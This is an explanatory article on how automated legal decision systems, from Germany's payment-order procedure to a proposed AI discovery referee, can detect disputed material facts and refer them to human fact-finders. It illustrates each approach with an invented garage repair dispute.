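# How automated legal systems can detect disputed facts and refer them to human fact-finders

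## What a disputed fact is and why automated decisions go wrong on it

An automated legal decision system is a computer program that decides legal cases, or drafts decisions for a person to sign, by applying legal rules to the facts of each case. Some courts, arbitration bodies and public agencies now use such programs. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) wrote for officials preparing new laws, counts a program as such a system if it makes a decision, recommends one to an official, or takes over part of the fact-finding, for example by matching one set of records against another.

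Legal decisions are easiest to automate when everyone agrees about what happened. When people disagree, legal systems have a fact-finder hear the evidence and decide what happened. The fact-finder may be a judge, juror, arbitrator, tribunal member or official. A program that leaves this decision to people must at least detect the disagreement and hand over either the whole case or the single disputed question. This handover is called a referral (engineers also call it "deferral" or "escalation"), and the event or measurement that causes it is called the trigger.

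### A garage, a customer and 1,800 euros

In an invented case, a garage sues a customer for 1,800 euros, the unpaid bill for a car repair. The customer accepts that he authorised 600 euros of work. The garage says he agreed to the other 1,200 by telephone after the mechanic found more to do, but he denies this. He also says the repair failed, which the garage denies. They disagree about when the garage delivered the car too, but the date does not affect the outcome.

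Suppose a court's program processes the claim before anyone has heard from the customer. Its work falls into four steps.

1. Intake. The garage fills in an online form and uploads its invoice.
2. Entry of the facts. The program turns the form into values: price, 1,800; work authorised, yes; work done, yes; paid, no.
3. Application of the rule. A customer who authorised work owes its price once the garage has done it. Every condition holds, so the customer owes 1,800.
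4. Result. The program issues an order to pay 1,800.

Step 3 is correct. If the customer is telling the truth, the error is the "yes" beside "work authorised", which was entered at step 2 on the garage's word alone. A more carefully written rule would not have caught it.

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes a program that encodes a large part of a citizenship statute in Prolog, a programming language built on logic. The program works backwards from a conclusion, such as that Peter is a British citizen, to the conditions for it, and prompts the user about any condition that neither another rule nor stored data settles. In the published sample session, the user enters that Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983 and that William is his father. After some questions about William, the program reports that Peter is a citizen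 and, on request, lists the rules and conditions behind that answer. It takes answers from only one user, who has no way to record that somebody else denies William is the father. This was not a failing in a program built as an experiment in expressing legislation, but a program of the same design that issued binding decisions would have the same gap, with worse consequences.

Newer systems draw their facts from more places. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, describes systems that get facts from data matching and from what the individual enters or uploads. It warns that large systems tend to collect data from many sources with little opportunity to verify them, and it advises agencies to check, where they can, any information that did not come from the person concerned. This is sound advice against bad data, but it helps the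 garage's customer less, because the invoice is authentic and the garage's records all agree, while his account differs from them.

Volume makes this worse. OPC lists a large number of inaccurate decisions in a short period among the risks of automation. A clerk who wrongly assumes that customers authorise everything on an invoice makes the mistake one file at a time and may come to question the assumption, whereas a program with that assumption built in can apply it to every garage claim in the country within a week.

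### Which disagreements matter

A question of fact concerns what happened, such as whether the customer said "go ahead" on the telephone. Whether a spoken "go ahead" binds him is a question of law, and evidence about the call can't answer it. *The Summary Judgment Framework*, a handout for law students (Gómez-Arostegui, 2025), gives the example of an injured plaintiff and a defendant who agree on all the facts, including that the defendant acted recklessly but without intent. The only remaining question is whether the law requires intent, which a judge can settle without hearing witnesses.

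A fact is material if the legal outcome depends on whether it is true. A fact is disputed if the parties give incompatible accounts of it, or if one of them denies it. A fact can be either without being the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* illustrates this with a plaintiff who sues for breach of contract and must prove a contract, a breach and a resulting loss. If the defendant concedes the contract and the breach but denies the loss, all three facts are material but only the loss is disputed.

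For the garage, assume a simple law: the customer owes the price of the work he authorised, and owes nothing if the repair failed.

| Question of fact | Garage | Customer | Disputed? | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the customer authorise work for 600? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did he agree by telephone to the extra 1,200? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the repair fail? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
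| When did the garage deliver the car? | One date | Another date | Yes | No |

If the repair worked, the customer owes 1,800 or 600, depending on the telephone call. If it failed, he owes nothing and the call doesn't matter. So whether a fact is material can depend on how the fact-finder answers another question. A program that tested whether the call matters only on the assumption that the repair had failed would wrongly drop it as irrelevant.

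Sometimes the fact-finder hears everyone and still cannot tell what happened, but must decide either way. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), a child protection case in the House of Lords, Lord Hoffmann described a binary system: "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened." The burden of proof determines which party loses if a fact remains unproved. The garage carries that burden on the telephone agreement, so if the evidence leaves the matter open, the court treats the agreement as never made. The standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be. In most civil cases, a party need only show that its version is more likely than not. Some civil claims require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

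A programmer may also decide, without meaning to, how a program treats a fact that nobody has established. Sergot and colleagues relied in most places on a closed-world assumption: "Anything which is not known is assumed to be false." For one section of the Act, this would have produced the wrong answer. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. Under the closed-world assumption, a program with no information about the parents would conclude that neither qualified and would fail to recognise the child as a citizen. Sergot and colleagues saw the problem and had the program question the user instead. In the garage case, a program using the same assumption would conclude that there was no objection because none was on file.

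### The American test for a dispute that needs a trial

The best-known legal definition of such a dispute comes from summary judgment, the procedure by which a US federal court decides all or part of a case without a trial. Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as worded in the US Supreme Court's *Amendments to Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2010), requires the party seeking judgment to show that there is "no genuine dispute as to any material fact" and that the law then entitles it to win. Earlier versions said "genuine issue", but according to a comment in the D.C. Courts' *Civil Rule 56. Summary Judgment*, the 2010 revision left the standard unchanged. The leading case, *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986), therefore still explains what the words mean.

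The case, published by FindLaw, was a libel suit by a lobbying group and its founder against a magazine. As public figures, the plaintiffs had to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the publisher knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. The magazine submitted a sworn statement from its writer that he had researched the articles at length and believed them. The plaintiffs replied that several of his sources were patently unreliable and that an editor had called the articles "terrible" before publication. The trial court ruled for the magazine. An appeals court revived the claim on nine statements, holding that the demanding standard of proof did not apply until trial. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back.

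Its test has two parts. A dispute is material if it might affect the outcome under the governing law, so a dispute over the garage's delivery date is not material. A dispute is genuine if a reasonable jury could find for the party opposing summary judgment. In deciding this, the judge must accept the opposing party's evidence, draw the justifiable inferences in its favour, and leave credibility to the jury. A mere "scintilla" of evidence is not enough. The standard of proof also matters, so evidence that would justify a trial under a "more likely than not" standard may fall short where the law requires clear and convincing proof.

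Gómez-Arostegui uses a collision at a crossroads to show what "genuine" adds. The plaintiff testifies that her light was green, so the defendant's must have been red. The defendant testifies that his was green. On that evidence alone the case goes to trial, because the outcome depends on whom the jury believes. Video from two shops then shows that a fault had given both drivers a green light. The plaintiff may still insist that the defendant's light was red, but no reasonable juror could agree with her, so the judge can rule without a trial. Similarly, in the garage case, two sworn accounts of an unrecorded telephone call make a genuine dispute, but a clear recording of the customer saying yes would end it, whatever he says now.

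UK courts draw a similar line in different words. A court there may dispense with a full trial where there is "no real prospect" of success and no other compelling reason to hold one (Sargeant, Izzidien and Steffek, 2025, *Topic Classification of Case Law Using a Large Language Model*).

The American test is harder to apply than to state. Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Anderson*, wrote that he could not work out what a trial judge was supposed to do under it. Gómez-Arostegui tells students that judges often must weigh the evidence on these motions, despite many opinions saying that they may not. This is a problem for automating the test. A program can detect that two parties contradict each other by comparing what they said, but to decide whether the contradiction is *genuine* it must judge how strong the evidence is, which is part of the fact-finder's work.

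Under Rule 56, a court that cannot decide the whole case may still record which material facts the parties do not genuinely dispute and treat those as established. A program could easily do the same, treating the 600 as authorised and referring the disputes about the telephone call and the state of the repair to a human fact-finder.

### Two ways to get a referral wrong

A missed dispute is a case that the program decides even though the parties disputed a material fact, or would have if its operators had heard both sides. The order for 1,800 is an example. A needless referral is a case that goes to a person even though nobody disputed a material fact and the program would have decided it correctly. An example would be sending the garage and the customer to a judge when they disagreed only about the delivery date.

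Reducing missed disputes tends to increase needless referrals, and vice versa. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 claims involve a disputed material fact and that the program would decide the other 800 correctly. A strict trigger, which requires the customer to write out a reasoned denial, might refer 150 cases, 120 of them disputed. The program would then miss 80 disputes and make 30 needless referrals. If the customer only has to tick a box marked "I disagree", the program might refer 420 cases, 180 of them disputed. It would then miss only 20 disputes but make 240 needless referrals.

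Computer scientists see the same trade-off in any task of selecting items from a larger set. Izzidien, Sargeant and Steffek (2024), in *LLM vs. Lawyers*, explain it in terms of recall (the share of the true cases that a search finds) and precision (the share of its finds that are true). A search that selects everything has perfect recall but poor precision. The trade-off holds only while the search method stays the same. When they searched 356,011 UK court decisions for summary judgment cases, keywords chosen by lawyers scored 0.78 on a measure that combines precision and recall, and Claude 2, a language model from 2023, scored 0.94. Finding a type of judgment is much easier than finding a dispute, but the result suggests that a better detector could reduce both errors at once, whereas a looser or stricter trigger reduces one only by increasing the other.

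A needless referral is also easier to notice than a missed dispute, because the judge opens the file and finds nothing to decide. A missed dispute leaves a file that looks like an undisputed case, particularly if the customer never replied. An agency that counts only the errors it can see will therefore be tempted to refer fewer cases.

Human judges miss disputes too. In *Tolan v. Cotton*, an excessive-force suit, the US Supreme Court vacated an appeals court's ruling because that court had failed to credit the evidence of the party opposing summary judgment. Such mistakes may affect people without lawyers more often. Izzidien and colleagues cite Canadian research in which courts granted summary judgment almost every time against people without lawyers, compared with 60–70% of the time when both sides had one. Weaker cases may explain part of that gap. But when people don't know how to present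 a disagreement in the form a court expects, a judge can easily conclude that they have none, and a program that reads forms could make the same mistake.

### Five views

There are five main views on how an automated system should handle disputed facts. One is to wait for a party to object, as courts do with payment orders, where a debtor's objection stops the quick procedure. Another is to compare the parties' accounts fact by fact, much as German judges are trained to do. Many engineers prefer a confidence threshold, which sends a case to a person whenever the program's estimated probability that its answer is correct falls below a set level. Others would leave whole classes of contested cases to people, whatever the program's confidence score. The opposing view is that machines can weigh conflicting evidence and find the facts themselves, in which case a program could decide what the garage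 and its customer said on the telephone.

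## Referring a case when a party objects

The oldest trigger for referral is a party's objection. The program sends the claim to the other side and stops if the other side disputes it. The best argument for this trigger is that a party can know facts that aren't in the court's files. In the garage case, the customer knows whether he agreed to the extra work, and the court can ask him with a letter and a reply form.

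If the program refers a case whenever a party objects, it also doesn't have to decide whether the dispute is genuine, as a court must under the American summary judgment test. It will send some hopeless denials to a judge, but it won't reject a good one because the customer worded it badly.

Civil courts already let parties settle facts by not contesting them. Under section 138(3) of the German Code of Civil Procedure, a court treats a fact as admitted if the opponent does not expressly deny it, unless the opponent's other statements show an intention to deny it. Similarly, under Rule 8 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, when a party has to answer a pleading, any allegation it does not deny counts as admitted, except one about the amount of damages. A program applies the same idea to whole claims if it asks for objections and treats the claims that nobody objects to as settled.

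### Germany's payment orders

The local court in Stuttgart began running such a program on 1 October 1982, according to the Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024), a report by the state's statistics office, and the other German states gradually followed. The program handles the *Mahnverfahren*, or payment order procedure, in which a creditor can get an enforceable order for a sum of money without a hearing. Šijanski and Barber, in *The German order for payment procedure (Mahnverfahren)*, describe its workings in detail, and the European Judicial Network's *Europäischer Zahlungsbefehl*, a page last updated in January 2026, gives the current rules. The garage's claim would go through these steps:

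1. Application. The garage names the parties, the sum and the court that would hear any lawsuit. It picks the type of claim from a catalogue, which had 46 entries when Šijanski and Barber wrote, and declares that the claim does not depend on work it has yet to do. It sends no evidence.
2. Automated check. The program checks the court's jurisdiction and the form of the application, and writes to the garage about any defect that the garage can repair. It passes unusually large sums and serious inconsistencies to a *Rechtspfleger*, a senior court officer with legal training who is not a judge. It does not examine whether the customer owes the money.
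3. Payment order. The court orders the customer to pay or object within two weeks. The order states that the court has not examined the claim, and an objection form comes with it.
4. First objection. The customer can use the form or write a letter, and he need not give reasons. A late objection still counts if the court has not yet issued an enforcement order.
5. Enforcement order. If the customer neither pays in full nor objects, the garage can apply for this second order, and must state what he has paid so far. The order has the force of a default judgment, so the garage can enforce it at once.
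6. Second objection. The customer has another two weeks to object, again without reasons.
7. Transfer. After a first objection, the case goes to a trial court only if the garage or the customer asks for this. After a second objection, it goes there automatically.

Unlike the program in the earlier example, the German program never records the work as authorised. It issues its order because the customer did not object, and anyone who reads the order can see that nobody has checked the claim.

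An objection shows that the customer disagrees, but not what he disagrees about. He may deny the telephone call, believe that the law is on his side, or have no money this month. The handover file, which the system passes to the fact-finder on referral, adds little about his reasons. As Šijanski and Barber describe it, the court prints out the contested order and a chronological record of the procedure, and adds the customer's letter if he wrote one instead of using the form. The trial court then gives the garage two weeks to set out its case as in an ordinary lawsuit. Under the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Entwicklung und Erprobung eines Online-Verfahrens in der Zivilgerichtsbarkeit* (2025), a government bill, the parties could continue in a new online procedure at this point. In either case, the judge starts without any findings or a draft judgment.

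Before a reform that parliament passed in 1976, German courts made a limited check of whether the claimant's own account would justify the claim if it were true. Parliament dropped that requirement, which opened the way to automation, and asked the government to report after three years on whether creditors were abusing the change. The Bundesregierung's *Bericht über die Frage der Notwendigkeit der Einführung eines neuen Straftatbestandes* (1980) found that some were. Courts in several large cities had seen a growing number of claimants, especially regular users, add unfounded or inflated charges, such as flat-rate collection costs and interest running from too early a date. The government replied that courts still had to follow up obvious doubts and could not leave this to the debtor.

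That reply was sensible, because a debtor who knows he owes the main sum may not notice that the interest starts a month early. He has no reason to object to the whole claim, so the wrong figure goes through. Some such checks now run automatically. The program does not issue an order if the interest exceeds the legal limit, and the procedure is closed to consumer loans with an interest rate more than 12 percentage points above the official base rate.

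### Volumes and objection rates

Creditors use the procedure heavily. North Rhine-Westphalia had 1,802,138 payment order cases in 2025, up from 1,272,211 in 2021, according to *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (2026) from the state's justice ministry (JM NRW). JM NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Zivilprozesssachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (2026) lists 211,809 new ordinary lawsuits in the state's local courts in 2025, less than an eighth as many. In Hesse, payment order cases rose from 429,312 in 2023 to 614,987 in 2025, according to the Hessisches Ministerium der Justiz's *Übersicht über den Geschäftsanfall in der ordentlichen Gerichtsbarkeit, bei den Staatsanwaltschaften* (2026).

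Šijanski and Barber put the national total for 2003 at nearly 9.5 million, with over 90% automated. The yearly total later fell well below that, though *Überschuldungsindex 2025*, a report on household debt (Mantseris, 2025), found that it rose in both 2023 and 2024.

These tables count applications but not objections. The Stuttgart court's record gives a rough upper limit on the share of debtors who object to the first order. Since 1982 the court has processed about 30 million automated cases and issued over 20 million enforcement orders, so about two thirds of cases reached that stage. The remaining third includes debtors who paid and creditors who gave up as well as debtors who objected, so probably well under a third of debtors objected to the first order. Some other debtors objected later, to the enforcement order.

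A low objection rate is weak evidence that the program misses few disputes. Creditors choose which claims to put into it, and the Service-Portal Berlin's *Mahn- und Vollstreckungsbescheid* (2026), a public guide to the procedure, recommends it to those who expect no objection, so most of the claims may be undisputed to begin with. The rate also doesn't distinguish debtors who never opened the letter from those who read it and agreed.

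The two sides also differ in experience. According to the statistics office, private individuals filed about 15,000 of the roughly 337,000 applications in Baden-Württemberg in 2023. Companies, lawyers, debt collectors and public bodies filed the rest, many of them using software that generates applications from their own records. A company that files thousands of claims a year knows what happens when a debtor does nothing, while many debtors are presumably seeing the form for the first time.

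### The European order for payment

The European Union has a similar procedure for cross-border claims. It has applied since December 2008 in every member state except Denmark, according to the European Commission. The creditor applies on a standard form, on which, as the research project EFFORTS (2022) explains in a guide to the procedure in Germany, it states the principal and any interest, penalties and costs. The regulation behind the procedure, No 1896/2006, differs from German law on several points:

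| | German payment order | European order for payment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | None | A description, without the documents |
| Check before the order | Form, jurisdiction and a few legal limits | Also whether the claim appears founded |
| Time to object | Two weeks, then two more after the enforcement order | 30 days, once |
| Reasons for objecting | None | None |
| After an objection | Lawsuit if either party asks; automatic after the second objection | Lawsuit, unless the creditor has asked to end the case |

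The European check is limited because the court works from the application form, and the regulation allows it to automate the examination. If the garage and the customer were in different countries, the garage would write on the form that it had an invoice and a mechanic who remembered the call. The claim would appear founded, and the court would learn of the dispute only if the customer objected.

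The European procedure gives debtors longer to object, which helps those who need advice. The more important difference is that the German procedure gives them a second chance to object, which does more for those who missed the first letter. A German debtor who was on holiday when the first order arrived can still stop the case after the enforcement order. Under the European procedure, the order becomes enforceable after 30 days, and the debtor must then rely on a review that the regulation reserves for exceptional situations, such as a failure to deliver the order in time.

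### Automated decisions by German authorities

Public authorities can't rely on a party's silence as civil courts do. Section 24(1) of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act makes the authority responsible for establishing the facts, even if nobody contests them. But a program collects only the facts its designers gave it a field for.

The third sentence of section 24(1) deals with this gap. An authority that uses automatic equipment to issue decisions must take account of factual statements by the person concerned that are significant for the individual case and that the automatic procedure would not pick up. Suppose a town charges for waste collection by household size, which its program reads from the population register. A resident writes that her son, who is still on the register, moved abroad in January. The program has no field for this, but the town must consider her statement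 because it affects the charge.

The sentence requires the authority to take her statement into account, but it does not require an official to read her letter. When programs could not read letters, taking a statement into account generally meant, in practice, that an official had to read it. An authority with a language model could now argue that software can consider the statement. But to consider it properly, a person or program must decide whether the son really moved.

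The *BayVwVfG*, Bavaria's own administrative procedure act, has no such sentence in its corresponding article. It requires authorities to consider all circumstances that matter in the individual case, including those in the person's favour. A Bavarian resident could rely on that general duty, but designers would not learn from the article that their program's fields may be incomplete.

Tax law is more explicit about who takes over. Birner's *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens*, a book on the law that modernised German tax procedure, treats section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code as one of three main provisions on fully automated decisions. Section 155(4) lets tax offices assess tax by computer alone, using the information they hold and the taxpayer's statements, as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the case. One such reason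 under the section is that the taxpayer has made an entry in the field that section 150(7) provides for this purpose.

Section 150(7) requires every return that could lead to a fully automated assessment to include a field where taxpayers can enter anything they think an official should handle. They need not show that the point is material or that the office's data are wrong, so referral depends on their judgement rather than the program's. They make the entry before the decision, whereas a German debtor objects to an order that already exists. The entry is separate from the right to ask for human intervention under EU data protection law.

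The same subsection has a rule much like the one on undenied facts. Employers, insurers and other bodies send data about taxpayers directly to the tax office, and the law treats these data as the taxpayer's own statements unless the taxpayer enters something different in the place provided. If an employer reports a salary of 42,000 euros and the employee believes it was 40,000, she has to enter her own figure. If she leaves the space empty, the employer's figure counts as hers, and no dispute appears in the file even though she and her employer disagree.

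This arrangement suits people who know that the office holds a wrong figure and where to correct it. It gives little protection to everyone else, whom an authority with a duty to investigate is supposed to help. A tax office that relied on the field alone would shift part of that duty onto the taxpayer.

### The agentic referee

The programs described so far issue a standard order or apply fixed rules. *The agentic referee* (Schwartz, 2026) proposes using the same trigger with an AI system that reads arguments and drafts rulings. Schwartz, a California judge, would use the system for discovery disputes, in which the parties to a lawsuit disagree about what documents and information they must give each other before trial. In the department where Schwartz presided until recently, the first open date for a motion was more than four months away.

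Both parties would have to agree to use the system. The AI would work only from the papers the judge would receive and from verifiable legal sources. It would address each request and objection in turn and propose a ruling with reasons, which both sides would see in full. Either side could object to any part. A judge would then decide the contested parts independently, without having to work through the rest. In a motion with a hundred disputed requests, the judge might need to decide only a handful.

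An objection of this kind is more informative than a German debtor's, because a party before the agentic referee objects to a particular ruling after reading the reasons for it, while the debtor objects to a whole claim. Suppose the AI ruled that a company need not search its old email because the search would cost 50,000 euros. The other side could reply that the figure is wrong, and the judge would know at once which fact was in dispute.

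Under Schwartz's proposal, judges would still decide on the most severe sanctions, such as those that end a case, and the procedure would be open only to parties who have lawyers and are of roughly comparable capacity. The second limit excludes most people who receive payment orders. It also implies that, in general, an objection is a reliable sign of a dispute only when both sides can read a draft critically and know what to do about it.

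Another difficulty is that California's court rules require court policies under which judges and staff take "reasonable steps" to verify AI output they use. If a judge had to check the whole draft before the parties saw it, the court would lose most of the time saved. Schwartz argues that the requirement could be met if the system is vetted beforehand, two opposing parties scrutinize the draft, and every objection is decided afresh, but accepts that the rule may otherwise need to change. This argument is plausible where the parties' interests conflict, but weaker where a mistake benefits both or neither wants to pay a lawyer to look for one.

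The proposal has no test results to support it. Discovery is also a fairly easy place to start, since many discovery disputes are about relevance and burden more than what happened between the parties. A judge would still hear the evidence on whether the customer authorised the repair.

### Denials that cost nothing

If an objection alone can stop an automated process, people who owe the money will object too. Objecting to a German payment order is free, as the Justizministerium Baden-Württemberg (2026) states in its advice to debtors, and requires no explanation. Kanzlei Hollweck's *Widerspruch gegen einen gerichtlichen Mahnbescheid*, a page that promotes a book on the subject, urges people to object even when the claim is fully justified, because otherwise they risk an enforceable order and a bad entry in their credit record. The page doesn't show how many debtors follow such advice, but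 the incentive it describes is real. A Stuttgart creditor gets an enforceable order in about six weeks if the debtor doesn't object, but must bring a lawsuit if the debtor does.

German law addresses this mainly after the transfer. Section 138 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires both parties to describe the facts completely and truthfully and to respond to the other side's assertions. A party may plead ignorance only of things it neither did nor perceived. The customer therefore can't tell the judge that he doesn't know whether he agreed to the extra work. If there was a call, he took part in it, so he has to say yes or no. He may, however, say that he doesn't know what the mechanic did in the workshop.

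German courts also expect a denial to be about as specific as the assertion it answers. If the garage pleads only that the customer "approved everything", a plain denial is enough. But if it pleads that he rang at ten on a Tuesday and accepted new brakes for 1,200 euros, he has to give his own version, for instance that the call was only about the collection date. If he just answers "not true", the judge may treat the garage's account as admitted. A debtor who objected only to gain time must then either concede or invent a story, and deceiving a court to avoid a debt can be fraud.

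However, these duties have no effect at the moment of referral, because the first objection contains no account of the facts that could be false or too vague. A debtor can object and then pay only if the creditor sues.

Costs are meant to discourage false denials. Šijanski and Barber explain that a payment order costs half the standard court fee and an ordinary lawsuit costs three times the fee, with the half already paid counting towards it. If the standard fee for a claim were 100 euros, the order would cost 50 and a lawsuit another 250, plus any lawyers' fees. The loser normally pays all of this, and the debt usually accrues interest in the meantime. A debtor who can pay and expects to lose would therefore normally lose money by falsely denying the debt.

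A costs order doesn't deter a debtor who can't pay the original debt. After a first objection, the creditor also has to advance the remaining court fee before the transfer. The garage may think this worth the risk to recover 1,800 euros, but many creditors would write off a claim of 90 euros, and a false denial would then succeed without anyone testing it.

The government's 1980 report contains the best evidence on what happens when objecting becomes easier. The reform had given debtors a ready-made objection form, made clear that they did not have to give reasons, and extended the deadline to two weeks. The deadline had usually been one week, and sometimes only 24 hours. After the reform, objections rose. The number of cases in which the claimant gave up after an objection also rose, doubling in some places, but the total number of civil lawsuits did not increase. The government concluded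 that debtors were now fending off unjustified claims.

The figures may also include good claims that creditors abandoned because they were too small to sue over, and claims that debtors objected to and then paid. The report does not separate these cases. Still, the figures suggest that letting debtors object for free and without giving reasons need not overwhelm the courts, at least for debts that creditors had selected as unlikely to be contested.

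A court could deter more false denials by charging for each objection or demanding reasons at the start. Both would also deter honest people who are short of money or bad at writing. The German procedure has the advantage of demanding detail once a judge is in charge, who can ask the customer what he means.

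## Comparing the parties' accounts fact by fact

After a party objects, someone still has to find out what the parties disagree about. One way is to compare their accounts fact by fact, checking whether they conflict and whether the conflict changes the outcome. A system that did this reliably would also give the judge a more useful handover file than an objection alone.

### The German judges' method

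German trainee lawyers learn a method for this called *Relationstechnik*, after the *Relation*, a written report in which one judge set out a case for colleagues. Judges vary it in practice, but the core works like an algorithm:

1. Sorting. The judge lists the facts that each party asserts, and separates those that the other party admits or fails to deny from those it disputes.
2. Claimant's account. The judge assumes that everything the claimant asserts is true. If the law would not give the claimant what it asks for even then, the claim fails and nobody needs to hear a witness.
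3. Defendant's account. The judge now assumes the defendant's version wherever the two differ. If the claimant would win anyway, it wins, again without evidence.
4. Evidence. If the two accounts lead to different outcomes, the judge identifies the disputed facts that make the difference, works out who bears the burden of proof on each, and hears evidence on those facts only.
5. Decision. The judge applies the law to the undisputed facts and the ones just found.

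If the claimant answers a defence with new facts, the judge adds another round before step 4. Suppose the customer says he has already paid, and the garage replies that the payment was for an earlier repair. The judge asks whether the claim would still succeed if that reply were true.

In the garage case, step 1 leaves three facts in dispute: the call, the success of the repair and the delivery date. On the garage's account, the customer owes 1,800 euros, so the claim survives step 2. On the customer's account, the repair failed and he owes nothing, so his defence survives step 3. The judge therefore needs evidence on the repair and perhaps on the call. It makes sense to start with the repair, because a finding that it failed would end the case and no finding about the call could.

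A programmer can write steps 2 to 4 compactly. Let f be the legal rule, which takes a full set of facts and returns the sum owed. Let u be the undisputed facts, g the garage's version of the disputed ones and k the customer's. Step 2 computes f(u, g), which is 1,800, and step 3 computes f(u, k), which is 0. The results differ, so the program looks for the disputed facts that caused the difference. A disputed fact is material if switching it from one party's version to the other's changes the value of f for at least one combination of answers to the remaining disputed facts.

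The garage case has three disputed facts, which make eight combinations. The test picks out the repair and the call, but not the delivery date. The call is included because it changes the sum whenever the repair worked. Ten disputed facts would make 1,024 combinations. No judge would go through them one by one, but a computer can check them almost instantly.

The program must still carry out steps 2 and 3, because if it only searched the two accounts for contradictions, it would send some cases to a judge unnecessarily. Suppose the garage says the customer agreed to the extra work by telephone on Tuesday, while he says there was no call and he agreed to it at the counter on Wednesday. Their accounts conflict on both conversations. The switching test would flag both, because he would not owe the extra 1,200 euros if neither had taken place. But neither party claims that. He owes the money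 on either account, and a German court would normally rule for the garage on the customer's own version without hearing evidence.

The method should also be easier to automate than the American summary judgment test, because steps 1 to 3 compare what the parties assert and leave the strength of their evidence for later. Someone must still decide whether a denial is specific enough to count.

This method is weaker when a party leaves something out. If the customer writes only that the bill is far too high, the judge has nothing to compare with the garage's statement about the telephone call, and step 1 could classify the call as undisputed. In a German court, the judge should ask him about it. Section 139 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires the court to discuss the facts with the parties, so far as necessary, and to have them complete their statements. A program that followed the five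 steps without asking such questions would miss disputes when people write badly, even if it reasoned well afterwards.

### The Pleadings Game

In the early 1990s the computer scientist Thomas Gordon built a program to identify disputes while the parties were still pleading. His book *The Pleadings Game* (1995) treats the exchange of pleadings as a two-player game whose purpose is to find out which issues need a trial. The program enforces the rules, records what each player has conceded and works out the consequences.

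The claimant opens with the main claim. Players can concede a statement, deny it or support it with an argument built from facts and legal rules, and the opponent can reply with a counterargument. Because legal rules have exceptions, the program needs a logic in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Gordon used one called conditional entailment, devised by Hector Geffner and Judea Pearl. Players have to answer only statements that are relevant to the main claim. When they have answered all of these, the pleading ends and the program lists the ones they still disagree on as the issues for trial. If their concessions already settle the main claim, they don't need a trial.

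The garage would first claim 1,800 euros. The customer would deny owing it, and the garage would argue that he authorised the work and that its mechanic did it. The customer would accept both points for 600 euros of the claim, but deny the telephone agreement and argue that the repair failed. The garage would deny that the repair failed. The program would then list two issues for trial: whether the customer made the telephone agreement and whether the repair failed. It would leave out the delivery date because neither party has used it in an argument.

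Gordon's players can also argue about the law, including whether a rule is valid and which of two conflicting rules takes priority. If the customer argued that a consumer statute overrides the ordinary rule on repair contracts, and the garage denied it, the list would include that question too. A referral system would have to separate it from the factual questions, because hearing the mechanic would not help a judge decide which rule takes priority.

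Gordon tested the program on examples from Article Nine of the Uniform Commercial Code, the American law on loans secured by personal property. The players had to state everything in a formal language, which a garage owner would not do. But the program shows that computers could do the reasoning more than thirty years ago. Finding the disputes between two accounts is fairly easy once both are lists of formal statements, but turning a customer's letter into such a list is much harder.

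### A shared document for both parties

One solution is to have the parties set out their accounts in a form that is easy to compare. German law barely limits how lawyers write their briefs, and judges often have to extract the relevant facts from long, repetitive texts with different structures. Many judges, and some lawyers, draw up a two-column table by hand. In 2021 a working group of presidents of Germany's higher courts proposed that the parties plead in a single digital file, the *Basisdokument*. The University of Regensburg built a prototype, and four regional courts (Hannover, Landshut, Osnabrück and Regensburg) tried it in real cases from February 2023 to June 2024, as Mielke and Wolff report in *Das digitale Basisdokument*.

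The claimant writes in the left-hand column and the defendant in the right. Either can answer a particular passage of the other's text, or add a later point where it belongs instead of in a new brief. The judge can put questions and hints beside the passage they concern. The parties have to divide their text into sections but can otherwise write what they like, at any length. This makes the sorting in step 1 easier, but someone still has to read both columns to see whether a paragraph on the right denies the one beside it, admits part of it or addresses something else.

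Sixty judges took part. They had trouble finding lawyers who would join them:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Judges or claimants put the case forward | 104 |
| At least one side refused | 72 |
| The case dropped out for another reason | 15 |
| Both sides agreed to take part | 17 |
| Both sides made all their submissions in the shared document | 2 |

The last row comes from the project's final report, Althammer, Wolff and colleagues' *Abschlussbericht des Forschungsprojekts Reallabor Basisdokument* (2024), which records at least 70 further cases in which judges tried to recruit the parties informally. Lawyers did not want extra work for a research project, and most refusals had little to do with the idea itself. The pilot also had to follow the ordinary rules on electronic filing, so lawyers had to send every version through their official mailbox, and in two cases software converted the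 working file to a PDF on the way.

One of the two complete cases was a simple dispute over a sale. In the other, the buyer of a building alleged numerous defects, and the lawyers also filed ordinary briefs to be safe. The judges in both cases said that the disputed points emerged clearly. In the sale case, one lawyer agreed, while the other thought the points had been obvious anyway. In the building case, the buyer's and seller's lawyers saw little improvement, one of them because the case depended mainly on a question of law, but a third party's lawyer found the disputes easier to see. A judge in another case expected the largest gain in mass litigation, where a 50-page claim may contain only one page about the individual case.

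The layout may also create disputes. Two of the lawyers thought that they or their colleagues would feel a need to fill an empty space beside the opponent's paragraph. One expected clients to ask, "Why didn't you write anything about this?" The judges had noticed no such effect. If it does occur, it would matter more in an automated system than in court, because a judge can recognise a denial that a lawyer added for completeness, while a program that counts denials would refer the case to a human fact-finder.

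The lawyer who worried about clients also admitted that a little chaos in the briefs can be useful, because it sometimes lets a lawyer argue on appeal that a point was raised somewhere in them. This is a reason to expect some resistance to any system that makes disputes easy to find, since some parties don't want the other side or the judge to see exactly what they have and haven't denied.

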